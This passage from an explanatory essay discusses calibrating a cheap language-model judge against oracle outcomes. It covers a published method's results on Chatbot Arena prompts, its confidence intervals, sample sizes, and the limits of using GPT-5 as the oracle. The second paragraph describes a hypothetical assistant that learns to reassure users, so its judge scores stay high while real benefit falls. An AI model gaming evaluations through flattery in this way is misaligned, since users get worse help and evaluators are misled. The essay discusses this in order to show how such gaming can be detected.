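For the second part, the prediction for each answer comes from a regression fitted without that answer, because otherwise the errors would look smaller than they are. If the average prediction is 0.70 and the oracle's values in the sample average 0.02 lower than predicted, the estimate is 0.68.

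The check in the fifth step addresses the danger that Liang and colleagues found. Suppose a plain assistant's answers that score 8 out of 10 lead to an average benefit of 0.7. A second assistant, tested with the same prompts and judge, learns to reassure its users, so its answers also score 8, but their average benefit is only 0.5. A regression fitted to the first assistant would predict 0.7 for the second. Measuring a sample of the second assistant's outcomes would reveal this error of 0.2, but a good correlation between scores and benefit for the first assistant would not.

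Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems, one of which was deliberately unhelpful. With oracle values for 5% of the answers, it put 99% of the pairs of systems in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of using the oracle throughout. Across all the settings they tried, it ordered 94% of the pairs correctly. The unhelpful system makes this task easier. It is in four of the ten pairs, so a method that recognized only that system and guessed on the other pairs would be right 70% of the time, which is still well below 94%.

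The method also gave much more accurate margins of error. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the cheap judge's raw scores as oracle values, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. When they calibrated the scores and allowed for uncertainty in the calibration, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The three systems that resembled the original one or improved on it passed the check, while the unhelpful system failed because its oracle values were on average 0.31 lower than predicted.

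The oracle in this experiment, however, was GPT-5, so the "true value" was the score that a more expensive language model would have given. Landesberg and Narayan say so, and they suggest that human ratings or business results would take its place in practice. They showed that a cheap judge, after calibration, can predict the average scores of an expensive one. If GPT-5 gives higher scores to a confident tone or complete coverage of a scoring guide, the calibrated judge will reproduce that preference.

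Using real long-term outcomes instead of GPT-5's grades would add difficulties, the most basic of which is delay. GPT-5 can grade a sample within minutes. If an outcome takes a year, the evaluator can calibrate the judge today only on last year's systems, and must wait another year for a sample to show whether the calibration works for the current system. By then the developer will probably have replaced that system.

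Real outcomes are also noisy, since a person's health or income depends on many things besides one answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs about 780 outcomes for each system. An error of 0.3 standard deviations requires only about 90. Detecting small harms that affect many users therefore takes a lot of data.

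The calibration also assumes that the answers with a known outcome are representative, at least among answers with similar scores and lengths. With GPT-5 as the oracle, the researchers can choose the sample at random. When the outcomes come from people, some will not reply after a year, and those whom the advice served badly may be the least likely to respond. The calibrated scores would then be too favorable, and a second sample missing the same people would not reveal the error.

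Opposite errors in different groups of users can also cancel out in an average, the kind of problem that CaLLM is meant to reduce. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest checking the errors separately at different levels of the judge's score. This check helps only if the groups tend to receive different scores.

Evaluators could shorten the wait by using an intermediate outcome. For example, a dental hygiene student's result in next month's practical assessment is closer to the real aim than a judge's score, and it is available long before any effect on patients. But the assessment is also a stand-in. A coach could improve students' results without making them better at treating patients, so evaluators would still have to follow at least some of those students into practice.
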